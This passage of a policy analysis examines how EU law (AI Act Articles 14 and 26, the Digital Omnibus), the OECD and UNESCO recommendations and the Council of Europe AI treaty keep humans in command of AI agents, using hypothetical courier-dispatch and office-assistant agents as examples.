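For a delivery platform, the human in "human-in-command" could be the operator, its managers, its couriers or the national parliament. In its 2017 opinion, the EESC applies the term to workers but says governments and the social partners have the power to shape how AI enters the workplace. The Expert Group's definition fits the organisation that deploys the system. The ILO's commission calls for workers and managers to negotiate.

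In January 2025, EESC members disagreed over whether keeping humans in command required new legislation. The majority backed an opinion on AI at work, summarised in the EESC's *Pro-worker AI*, that called for new or amended laws to close gaps in workers' protection and keep humans in control in all human-machine interactions. Members from the Employers' Group proposed a replacement text, printed in the EESC's *Pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2025). They agreed that AI "must always follow the human in command principle", but argued that EU law already followed it and that more legislation was unnecessary. The EESC reports that the majority's opinion passed by 142 votes to 103, with 14 abstentions. The employers could consistently defend the principle while rejecting new rights for workers, because the human in command can be the employer.

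While the EU was debating the Digital Omnibus, the European Trade Union Confederation called for a future Quality Jobs Act to include the human-in-command principle. The demand, published by industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, includes a right for workers "to challenge and overturn automated decisions". That right would be much more specific than anything in the 2017 opinion. But it is closer to an override than to command, because a worker who can overturn a suspension still has no say in whether an agent issues suspensions.

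Users may have no command either. Suppose a firm requires an employee to arrange all travel through its AI assistant. She can approve or reject every booking but may not call the hotel herself, so she is in the loop while her employer is in command. A courier who dislikes the agent can delete the app, but that option gives little command to someone with no other income.

### When nobody can afford to switch the agent off

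Suppose the courier platform's managing director is allowed to switch off the agent whenever she likes. She employed forty dispatchers two years ago but has since let them go. The agent now handles 3,000 orders an hour on a Friday evening. If she switches it off, deliveries stop and the restaurants move to a competitor, so it is not obvious that she is still in command.

The director has the authority to switch off the agent, and she can still choose to do so even though it would be costly. Airlines have grounded entire fleets after a crash. But if everyone knows that she will never use the switch, it hardly limits what the agent does. The size of the loss probably matters less than whether she could have kept it smaller, and much of it results from her decision to dismiss the dispatchers without arranging a substitute. The Expert Group's guidelines recommend a fallback plan as part of technical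 robustness, and the same plan would keep her in command. If the platform could return to a simple program that assigns each order to the nearest courier, and practised doing so every few months, she could switch off the agent at a tolerable cost. An inspector could check that the plan is being practised by asking when the last drill took place.

She could also restrict the agent without shutting it down completely. An agent acts through tools, so she could remove its access to the account system and let it keep assigning orders. It could then no longer suspend anyone, and customers would notice nothing. People can command an agent more precisely than many older systems because they can change its permissions one at a time.

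Competition is harder to deal with. If every delivery platform in the city uses a similar agent to cut costs, an operator that gives up automatic pay cuts may lose its customers to the others, even if every operator would prefer to stop. No operator can change this alone, but a law binding all of them could.

A software update can take the office assistant out of human command. Suppose the firm bought it in March to book travel, and in June the seller added payments and switched them on by default. Nobody at the firm decided that the software should pay invoices. Such changes seem ordinary, since ChatGPT began as a chatbot and now connects to other companies' applications. Someone in command would therefore have to decide again whether to use an agent each time it gains a tool.

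### What the AI Act has instead

The AI Act does not use the term "human-in-command", so the employers' 2025 claim that EU law already follows the principle must rest on the powers the Act creates.

The legislature holds the strongest of these. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited certain uses of AI, no matter who supervises them, and a company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It prohibits, for example, inferring people's emotions at work from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The operator therefore could not let the courier agent judge couriers' moods from their calls to the support line, even if a manager approved every result. This is command in Muller's sense, because lawmakers decided whether the use is allowed at all. But Article 5 contains no general ban on letting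 an agent set pay or suspend accounts.

Workers get much less. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, but not to obtain their consent. This duty now starts in December 2027. A 2002 EU directive goes somewhat further, requiring firms above a certain size to consult employees' representatives on decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised. The EESC's *Artificial intelligence*, an opinion on AI and jobs, recommended applying and reinforcing such duties when employers introduce AI, but employers can still go ahead without workers' agreement after consulting them.

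German law comes closer to giving workers command. A works council, the elected body that represents a firm's employees, has a right of co-determination over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The employer may not introduce such a system until the two sides agree or a conciliation board decides. But in January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused a works council's request to stop an employer from allowing staff to use ChatGPT, partly because employees used private accounts and the employer could not see the data. That reason would not apply to an office assistant that runs on the firm's own accounts and logs every request. Self-employed couriers generally have no works council to exercise this right for them.

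The Act also gives some power to the person who oversees a high-risk system. Under Article 14, that person must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, a requirement that closely resembles the Expert Group's wording on command. The company that deploys the system must suspend its use if it has reason to believe the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. These duties apply only after someone has chosen to deploy the system.

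### How much the term requires

None of the policy texts that promote human-in-command attaches a penalty to it, and no court or regulator appears to have applied it. The Expert Group's version addresses an identifiable set of organisations, but almost any company can meet it, since a company that buys an AI system has usually decided when and how to use it. The ILO commission's version requires a human being to make the final decision, but does not specify which decisions count or which human makes them.

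Outsiders could check human-in-command fairly easily, an advantage its supporters rarely mention. Unlike the thought a manager gives to a suspension, a decision to deploy an agent leaves evidence, such as a contract, meeting minutes and a list of the tools the agent may use. Legislators could require a named director to approve each new permission in writing and show how the company would withdraw it. This would stop the office assistant from gaining the power to pay invoices through an update that nobody at the firm had noticed.

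The rule would help the couriers less. Their operator's directors are in command and want the suspensions, so they could comply fully by signing a permission for automatic suspensions and keeping a fallback program ready. The couriers would need a limit on what the directors may delegate, such as the Platform Work Directive's requirement that a human decide on suspensions.

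## Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act calls human control "human oversight" and assigns duties for it to providers and deployers. Article 14 sets out how the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market, must design the system for human oversight. Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, the company or public body that uses the system in its work. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page in its online edition of the Act, reproduces the wording as of 27 July 2026. By then the Digital Omnibus on AI had postponed the article's application but left all five paragraphs unchanged.

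### What the provider must build

Under paragraph 1, a provider must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. If the courier agent's dashboard shows only how many accounts the agent suspended that day, without names or reasons, the provider has probably breached paragraph 1, even if the platform employs many managers to monitor the dashboard.

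Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The paragraph doesn't mention ordinary financial loss, so even if Article 14 covered the office assistant, it would be hard to read it as a protection against forged invoices.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures proportionate to the system's risks, its "level of autonomy" and the context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system where technically feasible, specify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the courier agent, a built-in measure might be software that holds every suspension for ten minutes. A measure for the deployer might be an instruction to keep a trained manager on shift whenever the agent has access to the account system. The Act leaves the provider a good deal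 of room to choose, and the instruction costs it almost nothing.

The reference to autonomy matters most for agents. An agent that closes accounts by itself needs stronger oversight measures than a model that only scores couriers for a manager to review. But the Act has no scale of autonomy and no threshold above which a particular measure becomes compulsory, so the provider first judges which measures are needed, and an authority may later disagree.

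### What the overseer must be able to do

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Applied to a manager who oversees the courier agent, the list comes to this:

- **Understand and monitor.** She knows what the agent can and can't do reliably, and can notice when it behaves oddly, for example when suspensions triple in one district.
- **Stay aware of automation bias.** She knows that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output.
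- **Interpret.** She can tell what a fraud score of 0.8 means and what it was based on.
- **Disregard, override or reverse.** She can decide not to use the agent in a particular case, or undo what it did.
- **Intervene or stop.** She can halt the agent with a "stop" button or something similar, and it comes to rest in a safe state.

The provider's duty is to make these things possible, so it is not in breach if a manager understands the agent perfectly but never overrides it. The duty on automation bias is weaker than commentators sometimes suggest, because the provider only has to enable the overseer to "remain aware" of the tendency. A warning on the dashboard and an hour of training might be enough, even if they don't change the overseer's decisions.

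The drafters seem to have had scoring models in mind, since they single out automation bias in systems that provide information or recommendations for people's decisions. A person can disregard a recommendation, but if an agent suspended a courier's account an hour ago, that person can only reverse the suspension, and the courier has still lost an hour's income. Some of an agent's actions can't be reversed, such as sending an email that the recipient has already read.

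Stopping an agent is also more complicated than stopping a scoring model, which just returns no more scores. If the manager stops the courier agent at eight on a Friday evening, couriers are on the road with food in their bags, and some may be halfway through an automatic fraud check. A safe state would presumably let them finish their deliveries, cancel pending suspensions and pass new orders to a simpler program. The provider would have to design all of this in advance, which makes the stop requirement more demanding than it looks and probably the most useful of the five for agents.

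Paragraph 4 does not require a person to approve a decision before it takes effect. The provider may put the manager in the loop or on the loop, as the Expert Group defines those terms. If the agent suspends 200 couriers overnight and she can restore them all in the morning, the system has the override that paragraph 4 requires. A courier's lawyer could still argue that nobody oversaw the system "effectively", as paragraph 1 requires, and a court would have to decide what that word means.

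### The two-person check

Only paragraph 5 requires human approval before the deployer acts. It applies to remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. If a stadium used such a system to find banned fans, where data protection law allowed this, two trained employees would have to confirm each match before a steward turned anyone away.

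This is much closer to a rule that an inspector can check, because it specifies who must act, what they may not do, and the minimum number of people required. The inspector could ask for the two confirmations and compare their times, although both employees could have clicked "confirm" without looking.

The requirement of two separate checks does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This exception covers a large share of the uses that worry people most. The rest of Article 14 still applies in those fields.

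Couriers would rarely benefit from paragraph 5. Some delivery apps ask for a selfie at login to check that the person working is the account holder. Because the software compares one face with one stored photograph, the Act treats this as verification and excludes it from the entry on remote identification. Paragraph 5 therefore gives a courier no right to have two people check her picture when the software fails to recognise her.

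### The deployer's overseers

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The wording is from *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The deployer remains free to organise its own staff and resources, so the Act does not limit how many couriers, or how many decisions per hour, one person can oversee.

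Authority is the hardest of these conditions to verify. A training certificate shows that the manager attended a course, but it is harder to show that she can restore a suspended courier without having to explain to her own boss why fraud losses went up. In *AI's human in the loop means you*, an opinion piece for the technology site The Next Web, Victoria McClune (2026) describes companies that laid off senior staff and now pay them as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. These contractors may know the work better than anyone else at the company, but they are in a weak position to switch off the software because the company can drop them at the end of the month.

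McClune also complains that nobody explains how to carry out the duty, how to enforce it or who the person is. This is only partly fair, because the deployer chooses the person, Article 14 describes what that person must be able to do, and the Act provides for supervisory authorities and fines. But neither article specifies whether one manager can oversee 5,000 couriers.

### Fines and supervisors

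Article 99 sets the maximum fines. It covers Article 14's oversight requirements indirectly, by penalising providers who breach Article 16, which requires them to make sure that their high-risk systems meet these and the Act's other design requirements. Deployers can be fined directly for breaching Article 26. In both cases the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. A platform group with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, well below the maximum for using a prohibited system.

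Member states write the detailed penalty rules, and their authorities will usually enforce them. However, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, gives the European Commission's AI Office exclusive power over an AI system built on a general-purpose model if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both. National authorities remain responsible for such systems in some sectors.

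If a large model developer sold a ready-made courier agent, the AI Office would therefore examine the developer's design, and a national authority would examine how the delivery platform staffs its oversight. Each regulator could find that the company the other supervises was mainly at fault. A platform that built the agent itself on a bought model would be both provider and deployer, and would normally answer to the national authority in both roles.

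### Which systems are covered

All these duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, such as certain medical devices, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its intended use appears in Annex III, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard divides into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

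The employment entry in Annex III extends to self-employment. It covers systems meant for decisions on the terms or termination of a working relationship, for allocating tasks according to individual behaviour or personal traits, and for monitoring and evaluating people's performance. The courier agent does all of this. It sets pay, suspends accounts and uses each courier's past acceptance rate when offering orders. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat very similar systems as high-risk, so the courier agent is almost certainly high-risk too.

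Under Article 6(3), a system in a listed area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares an assessment. Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, points out in its guide to the draft that this exemption is never available to a system that profiles people. The courier agent evaluates each courier's reliability from personal data, which is profiling, so the platform cannot use the exemption. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before selling the system and register it in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept both duties.

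Adding a manager who approves each suspension would not take the agent out of the high-risk class either. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft's reasoning is that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose or the area in which it is meant to work. The law requires oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider can't use that oversight as proof that a system isn't high-risk. This is sensible, because otherwise a company could avoid the rules on effective oversight by promising oversight of unknown quality.

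The office assistant probably isn't high-risk, because booking trains, writing to suppliers and paying invoices are not on the list and the assistant is not part of a regulated product. Yet it acts with less supervision than many high-risk systems. A hiring tool that only ranks applicants for a recruiter is high-risk, while the office assistant can empty a bank account without falling under Article 14. Both routes into the high-risk class depend on what a system is for, and its autonomy affects how strong the oversight must be only once it is in that class.

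### When the user gives a general agent a high-risk task

Classification by purpose works well for a product with one purpose, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent, which may book a hotel and then read job applications. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal duties depend on what it does and in which field. This adds to the difficulty, because a new request can move a general-purpose agent into a different field.

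Suppose a warehouse manager asks an AI office assistant to pick the best five candidates from forty applications. The employment entry in the Act's list of high-risk uses covers both filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Whether the assistant was already a high-risk system before she asked depends first on what its seller wrote. The law firm Freshfields explains that the Act defines "intended purpose" by the provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. Under the draft guidelines, terms of service that exclude high-risk uses will not be enough if the rest of the material suggests otherwise. Gowling WLG, another law firm, adds that the provider of a system with several possible uses must describe them. If the seller's website shows the assistant sorting CVs, the seller is the provider of a high-risk system and must give its customers everything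 Article 14 requires.

In the example, however, the seller has consistently limited the assistant to travel, correspondence and invoices. Under Article 25, a deployer takes over the provider's duties if it changes the intended purpose of an AI system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. The firm would then have to build in the oversight measures, write the technical documentation and complete the conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. It probably has nobody who could do any of this.

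It is less clear whether a single request changes the "intended purpose", and the text of the Act does not settle the question. The definition refers to the provider's documents, which the manager has not altered. It would also be strange for a firm to become a provider one day and stop being one the next. On the other hand, the forty applicants face the same risk as applicants sorted by a specialised hiring tool, and Article 25 would be pointless if a deployer could never change a purpose that someone else had written down. A reasonable test would be whether the firm adopted the new use, for instance by telling managers to sort applications this way or by tolerating the practice for months. It is more doubtful that the firm would be responsible for one employee who broke a clear internal rule.

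Under Article 25, the original provider normally has to cooperate with the company that takes over its role, and supply technical information and access. But it does not have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The exclusion that keeps the assistant out of the high-risk class therefore also frees the seller from helping a customer who ignores it. This is fair to a careful seller, but it may leave responsibility for overseeing the applicants' treatment with a firm that can't examine how the product works.

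The seller controls the software, so besides excluding the use in writing, it could make the assistant refuse to rank applicants, or remove that function unless a customer has bought a version with proper oversight. Article 25 does not require either measure of a seller whose product was not originally high-risk.

Passing the task to a second agent would not help the firm, because the draft's rule on linked components would still apply. Enzai, which sells AI governance software, reads the rule as applying the duties to the whole group of agents, including the one that coordinates the others. If the office assistant sent the forty applications to a separate screening agent and emailed rejections based on its answer, the firm could not defend the assistant by saying it only passed messages along. *Classification of high risk AI systems*, a note by the Portuguese law firm PLMJ, predicts that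 supervisors will certainly take the non-binding guidelines into account.

### The missing standard

The European standard on human oversight, still a draft in October 2026, could answer some practical questions Article 14 leaves open, such as how quickly a system must stop when an overseer interrupts it or how a provider should test whether overseers notice errors.

Companies can consult a guide to Article 14 published by AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI, although following it creates no presumption of compliance. The European Commission can also adopt "common specifications", its own technical rules, which stand in for a missing standard. The Omnibus calls on the Commission to have standards, specifications or other support ready in time for the new dates.

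### The postponement and the arguments about it

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. The Omnibus entered into force six days before that deadline and moved it to 2 December 2027, so no authority can fine anyone under Article 14 or 26 before then. The deadline for AI in regulated products moved back a year, to 2 August 2028. For AI in machinery, the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by the same date.

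The legislators justify the delay by citing missing standards and national authorities. In the Omnibus recitals, they expect that starting the duties anyway would have increased costs significantly, and warn that countries might have interpreted the rules differently. Article 14 gives this argument some weight, because without a standard, a small provider would have had to work out for itself what "effectively overseen" means and risk a fine if it was wrong. In a country without a competent authority, it would also have had nobody to confirm its interpretation.

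Yet companies had known the text of Article 14 since 2024. A provider can add a stop button or show a manager why an account was suspended without a European standard, and the most basic failures of oversight are easy to recognise. The delay also benefits those who caused it, by giving more time to governments that missed their deadlines and companies that postponed preparing for the law. The couriers, who had no part in the missed deadlines, will work without this protection for at least sixteen more months.

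Legislators did reject the Commission's even looser proposal, which would have tied the start of the duties to the readiness of standards and other support, up to a final date. They set fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman (2026) notes in a client briefing on the final text. Companies can now plan for a known date, but it may arrive before the oversight standard is ready. The argument for another postponement would then be as good as it was in 2026.

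The grace period for existing products may matter more than the sixteen-month delay. Under the Omnibus, a provider that lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties start can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. A company that sold its first courier agent in November 2027 could sell identical copies in 2029. The exemption, in Article 111, refers to "operators", which the Act defines to include deployers, so a platform that used one of these copies would probably be exempt from Article 26 as well.

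A significant change to the design ends the exemption. A lift or an X-ray machine could go many years without one. Agents change faster, because their developers replace the language model, add tools and rewrite instructions several times a year. Letting the courier agent suspend accounts, when before it could only assign orders, should certainly count as significant. Replacing its language model with a newer version is harder to classify, because the agent may decide differently while its dashboard and tools look the same. Many agents could stay exempt for a long time if authorities treat such replacements as minor. If replacements count as significant, the grace period will be short for most agents, but a provider would have a reason to keep selling an outdated model.

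Pressure against further delay continued after the Omnibus became law. In late November, the Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act.

### The advisers' statement of November 2026

A week earlier, on 16 November 2026, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group, which both give it independent advice, had taken a similar position in a joint statement. *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's official page for the statement, summarises their view that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice". The advisers recommend that the EU enforce the AI Act effectively, avoid compromising existing legislation and let regulation evolve with the technology. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently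 of the companies that develop them.

According to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary by an institute concerned with human dignity and technology, the Commission's news page on the statement includes a call for "meaningful human oversight" and describes joint action by the two groups as unusual. "Meaningful" is no easier to measure than "effectively" in Article 14. The advisers are more precise about where oversight should be strongest. They argue that lower-risk applications may advance faster, but that deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards.

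The advisers' criteria would reach further than the Act does. The office assistant is not high-risk under the Act, but it can run for hours without anyone watching, and a bank transfer to a fraudster is often difficult to reverse. Under the criteria, it would need stronger oversight for payments, but hardly for train bookings, which the firm can usually cancel.

The Commission could not make this change alone. Under Article 7 it can add uses to Annex III, after considering factors that include how autonomously a system acts and how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome. But it may add uses only within the eight existing areas, and paying a supplier falls outside all of them. Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act, a few months after they agreed to postpone it.

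## Human agency and human determination in the OECD, UNESCO and related texts

Most countries have nothing like Article 14 of the AI Act, and their commitments to human control of AI are soft law. The two best-known texts, from the OECD and UNESCO, both used the term "human determination", meaning that people make the final choice and stay responsible for it even when an AI system does most of the work. The OECD replaced the term in 2024, but UNESCO still uses it and adds a condition about who may hand control to a machine.

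### The OECD's wording in 2019 and 2024

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five recommendations for governments and five principles for "AI actors", the organisations and people with an active role in developing, deploying or operating AI. Before ministers rewrote the principles in May 2024, the OECD (2024) reviewed the first five years in a report that quotes the old wording and gives reasons for changing it. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions now support the principles.

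| Principle | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Growth and well-being | Benefits for people and the planet | Adds environmental sustainability |
| 1.2 Values | Heading "Human-centred values and fairness"; safeguards "such as capacity for human determination" | Heading lists the rule of law, human rights, democratic values, fairness and privacy; safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", including against misuse |
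| 1.3 Transparency | People whom a system harms can challenge the outcome, using plain information about its factors and logic | They can still challenge the output, but plain information about factors and logic is due only "where feasible and useful" |
| 1.4 Robustness and safety | Includes traceability and risk management | Moves both to 1.5; adds overriding, repairing and decommissioning, and information integrity |
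| 1.5 Accountability | AI actors answer for their systems according to their roles | Adds traceability, risk management and responsible business conduct |

The drafters moved "human-centred values" from the heading of principle 1.2 into its first sentence because they wanted the heading to name what the principle protects. This probably makes no difference to developers, since the values listed underneath, such as dignity, autonomy and labour rights, hardly changed.

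Replacing "human determination" looks more important. In the ordinary sense, a manager who decides whether a courier loses her account has determined the outcome. If the agent decides while the manager watches and could step in, there is oversight, but arguably no human determination. Either arrangement fits the 2024 wording. The OECD's report recommends "human agency and oversight" as a safeguard against misuse without explaining what was wrong with the older term. The EU's Expert Group had used the same phrase for the first of its seven requirements, so the drafters may have wanted a shared vocabulary. Still, both versions introduce the safeguard with "such as" and let AI actors adapt it to the context, so a company could choose a different one.

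The new wording on misuse is more useful because it covers risks from "uses outside of intended purpose", such as a warehouse manager asking an AI office assistant to rank job applicants. Under the OECD's principle, unlike the AI Act, even a seller that has excluded this use in writing should provide some safeguard against it.

The change to principle 1.3 could hurt the couriers. An operator whose agent runs on a large language model may argue that it isn't feasible to explain the logic behind a suspension. The operator should still give the courier enough information to challenge the result, but she may have to do so without knowing which factors counted against her.

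### Override, repair, decommission

Under a new paragraph in Principle 1.4, mechanisms should be in place, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing "undue harm" or show "undesired behaviour". The OECD connects this addition to the risk of humans losing control of AI, a main topic at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

For the courier agent, overriding could mean restoring a suspended account, and repairing could mean correcting the fraud check that flagged it. Decommissioning an agent takes more than switching it off, because it may have logins, scheduled payments and unfinished tasks in other companies' systems. A firm retiring the office assistant would have to revoke its access to the bank account and cancel its scheduled transfers. The soft law is broader here, because the AI Act's stop requirement does not cover the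 office assistant.

The paragraph does not require a human to do any of this. In its summary of the changes, the OECD describes systems that people can override "by human interaction", but those words do not appear in the principle. A second program that cuts off the courier agent when suspensions triple would therefore comply. Such a program may be a better safeguard than a person for an agent that handles 3,000 orders an hour, as long as people set the limit and can change it.

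"Undesired" is a bigger problem, because the principle leaves open whose wishes count. An operator that wants its agent to suspend slow couriers will not consider the suspensions undesired. The couriers would have to argue that the harm is undue, and the OECD has no body that could hear their complaint.

### Who may cede control

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) covers human oversight and determination in paragraphs 35 and 36. Paragraph 35 says governments should ensure that ethical and legal responsibility for an AI system, at any stage of its life cycle, can always be attributed to physical persons or existing legal entities. The word "existing" rules out creating a new legal person to hold that responsibility. Elsewhere the Recommendation advises against giving AI systems legal personality, as the EESC did in 2017.

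If the courier agent wrongly closes an account, the operator therefore can't blame the agent. But the operator could blame the company that sold the agent, and that company could blame the developer of the language model. Under paragraph 35, one of them is responsible, but the paragraph doesn't help the courier find out which.

Under paragraph 36, people may sometimes rely on AI because it works better, but they must make the decision to cede control. They may cede it only in limited contexts, and they keep ultimate responsibility. They don't have to decide each case, so the platform's directors could let the agent suspend couriers by passing a single resolution. The requirement for a human decision therefore resembles human-in-command and is about as easy to meet. The restriction to limited contexts could constrain the directors more, but UNESCO does not define "limited".

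The condition also affects agents that pass parts of a task to other agents, which the drafters probably did not foresee in 2021. If the office assistant gives the hotel booking to a travel company's agent, along with the firm's card details, one machine has ceded control to another. To respect paragraph 36, the firm would have to decide beforehand which agents its assistant may use, and for what. An inspector could check this in the assistant's settings.

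UNESCO also recommends that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. "As a rule" allows exceptions, and some are sensible. A fully automatic defibrillator analyses a patient's heartbeat and delivers a shock without anyone pressing a button, because a delay could kill the patient. Software that chooses which of two patients gets the last intensive care bed also makes a life-and-death decision, but a doctor usually has time to make it instead. The Recommendation gives no test for which exceptions are acceptable, and a government could claim one for autonomous weapons.

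Neither example agent makes life-and-death decisions, but an earlier paragraph of the Recommendation, on proportionality, says that final human determination should also apply to decisions that are irreversible or difficult to reverse. The EU's scientific and ethics advisers used the same criterion five years later. Under both texts, an employee should approve the office assistant's payments, but the assistant could book refundable train tickets alone. The answer is less clear for the courier agent, because a manager can only partly reverse a suspension.

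### Oversight by the public

Paragraph 35 extends human oversight beyond the individual overseer to "inclusive public oversight", as appropriate. UNESCO presents this as following from the rule on responsibility without explaining why, but the reasons are easy to see in the courier example. The person who supervises the courier agent works for the operator and sees one suspension at a time. If the agent suspended couriers with foreign names twice as often as others, each case might look plausible to her, and only someone who could compare thousands of them would notice the pattern. She also has no standing to ask whether the city wants such an agent at all, whereas a union, a newspaper, a court or a parliament can ask this.

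None of them can do much without information. The OECD's 2024 report gives several examples of governments providing it, although it classes them as transparency measures. Helsinki and Amsterdam have public registers of the algorithms their administrations use. Spain's "Rider Law" of 2021 requires transparency from AI systems that influence working conditions. France, Germany and Italy go further and require employers to get the agreement of workers' representatives before using digital technology to monitor staff.

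A weakness of public oversight is that nobody in particular has to do it. An operator could publish a long description of its agent and treat the lack of complaints as approval. UNESCO combines a legal entity that must answer for the agent with outsiders who can question it, which makes more sense than either alone. But the phrase "as appropriate" lets each government decide how much public oversight it wants.

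### What the OECD and UNESCO monitor

The OECD monitors its principles mainly through a survey of national AI policies. Twice a year, contact points in each country report new initiatives to a database, with details such as budget and target group. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, and 41 of the 46 adhering countries had a national AI strategy. The report finds that "evidence indicates progress" on each of the five principles for AI actors.

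This is evidence of government activity. Under principle 1.2, the report describes mostly non-binding guidelines, along with work on privacy and bias, quality labels and proposed laws. None of these examples tests whether people can intervene in a running AI system. A country could therefore make progress on human determination, as the survey measures it, even if every agent in the country ran unsupervised. The Recommendation already asks governments to develop comparable indicators of how AI is deployed, so the OECD could measure overrides or response times without a new mandate. Its next report to ministers is due by 2029, and later ones may be up to ten years apart.

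UNESCO asks member states for periodic reports and helps them assess their own readiness through its Readiness Assessment Methodology, which covers a country's laws, institutions, economy, education and technical infrastructure. The results can show that a ministry has nobody qualified to examine an AI system, but they do not describe any particular system. Public bodies can use UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment to examine a specific system, including its human oversight, before they buy it. That assessment is voluntary, and the answers mostly record what the project team intends. Neither UNESCO nor the OECD collects data on how often overseers stop or correct deployed systems.

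### A treaty without a right to human review

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Early drafts contained a right to human review. The final text does not, and Amoroso (2025), in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, traces how it disappeared:

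- June 2022: the first draft includes a right to human review of AI decisions that affect people's rights, and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human.
- July 2023: the right to review is gone from the safeguards, but the option of dealing with a human remains.
- December 2023: the option is gone too. A phrase about the importance of human review survives in brackets.
- Final text: Article 15 requires "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" where an AI system significantly affects human rights, without mentioning human review.

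The drafting group met in private, so the record does not show who objected. Amoroso cites reports that the United States, which took part as a non-member, opposed binding language on human involvement, and that European negotiators conceded the point to secure more signatures. The Council's own Parliamentary Assembly had unanimously asked for human review to be restored.

Human oversight remains in the treaty's explanatory report, as an example of the guarantees that Article 15 requires. The passage is well suited to agents. It says that, where appropriate, a system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override itself, and should respond to its human operator. For the courier agent, such a constraint could be a daily cap on suspensions that only a manager can raise. But the report states that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, and Amoroso concludes that it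 makes human oversight the preferred safeguard without making it compulsory.

Amoroso thinks the duty exists anyway, because human rights law obliges states to take steps to prevent violations, including those by private companies. AI systems make strange errors that their developers cannot always predict, and people can catch many of these errors because humans and AI systems fail in different ways. A state that lets AI make decisions about people's rights with no human check would therefore neglect its duty to protect them. The argument is plausible for decisions such as refusing asylum. However, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the duty to protect human rights requires states to achieve a result but leaves them free to choose the means. A government could reply that testing, compensation and a quick appeal achieve the same result. The argument also depends on overseers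 catching errors, and Amoroso accepts that this takes good design, competent staff and a supportive organisation.

Two other provisions come close to human control. Article 7 requires states to respect individual autonomy. According to LexBlog's summary of the explanatory report, this means that individuals should have control over the use of AI and its impact on their lives. No article of the treaty gives couriers a say in whether the platform uses an agent at all, although that wording, read literally, would. Article 16 requires each state to assess whether it needs a ban or moratorium on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights. This fits Catelijne Muller's 2017 sense of command, except that a government can complete the assessment without banning anything.

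The treaty does not apply to national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although it does cover ordinary police work. Research on systems not yet in use is exempt unless testing could interfere with people's rights. For private companies that do not act on behalf of a public authority, each state may either apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary.

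The couriers' protection therefore depends on where they work. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles to private companies, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will apply the principles through the AI Act, so in an EU city the treaty adds little to the Act's oversight duties. The office assistant rarely affects anyone's human rights, so it would mostly fall outside the treaty.

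The treaty enters into force about three months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Dutch database showed no other ratifications by the end of June, although Albania, Armenia and Uruguay were among the countries that had signed since the previous autumn. Because the EU is not a Council of Europe member state, the treaty still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

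### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's government issued ethics guidelines for "human-centered AI" in December 2020 and a self-assessment checklist in February 2022. A statute, the AI Basic Act, has been in force since 22 January 2026.

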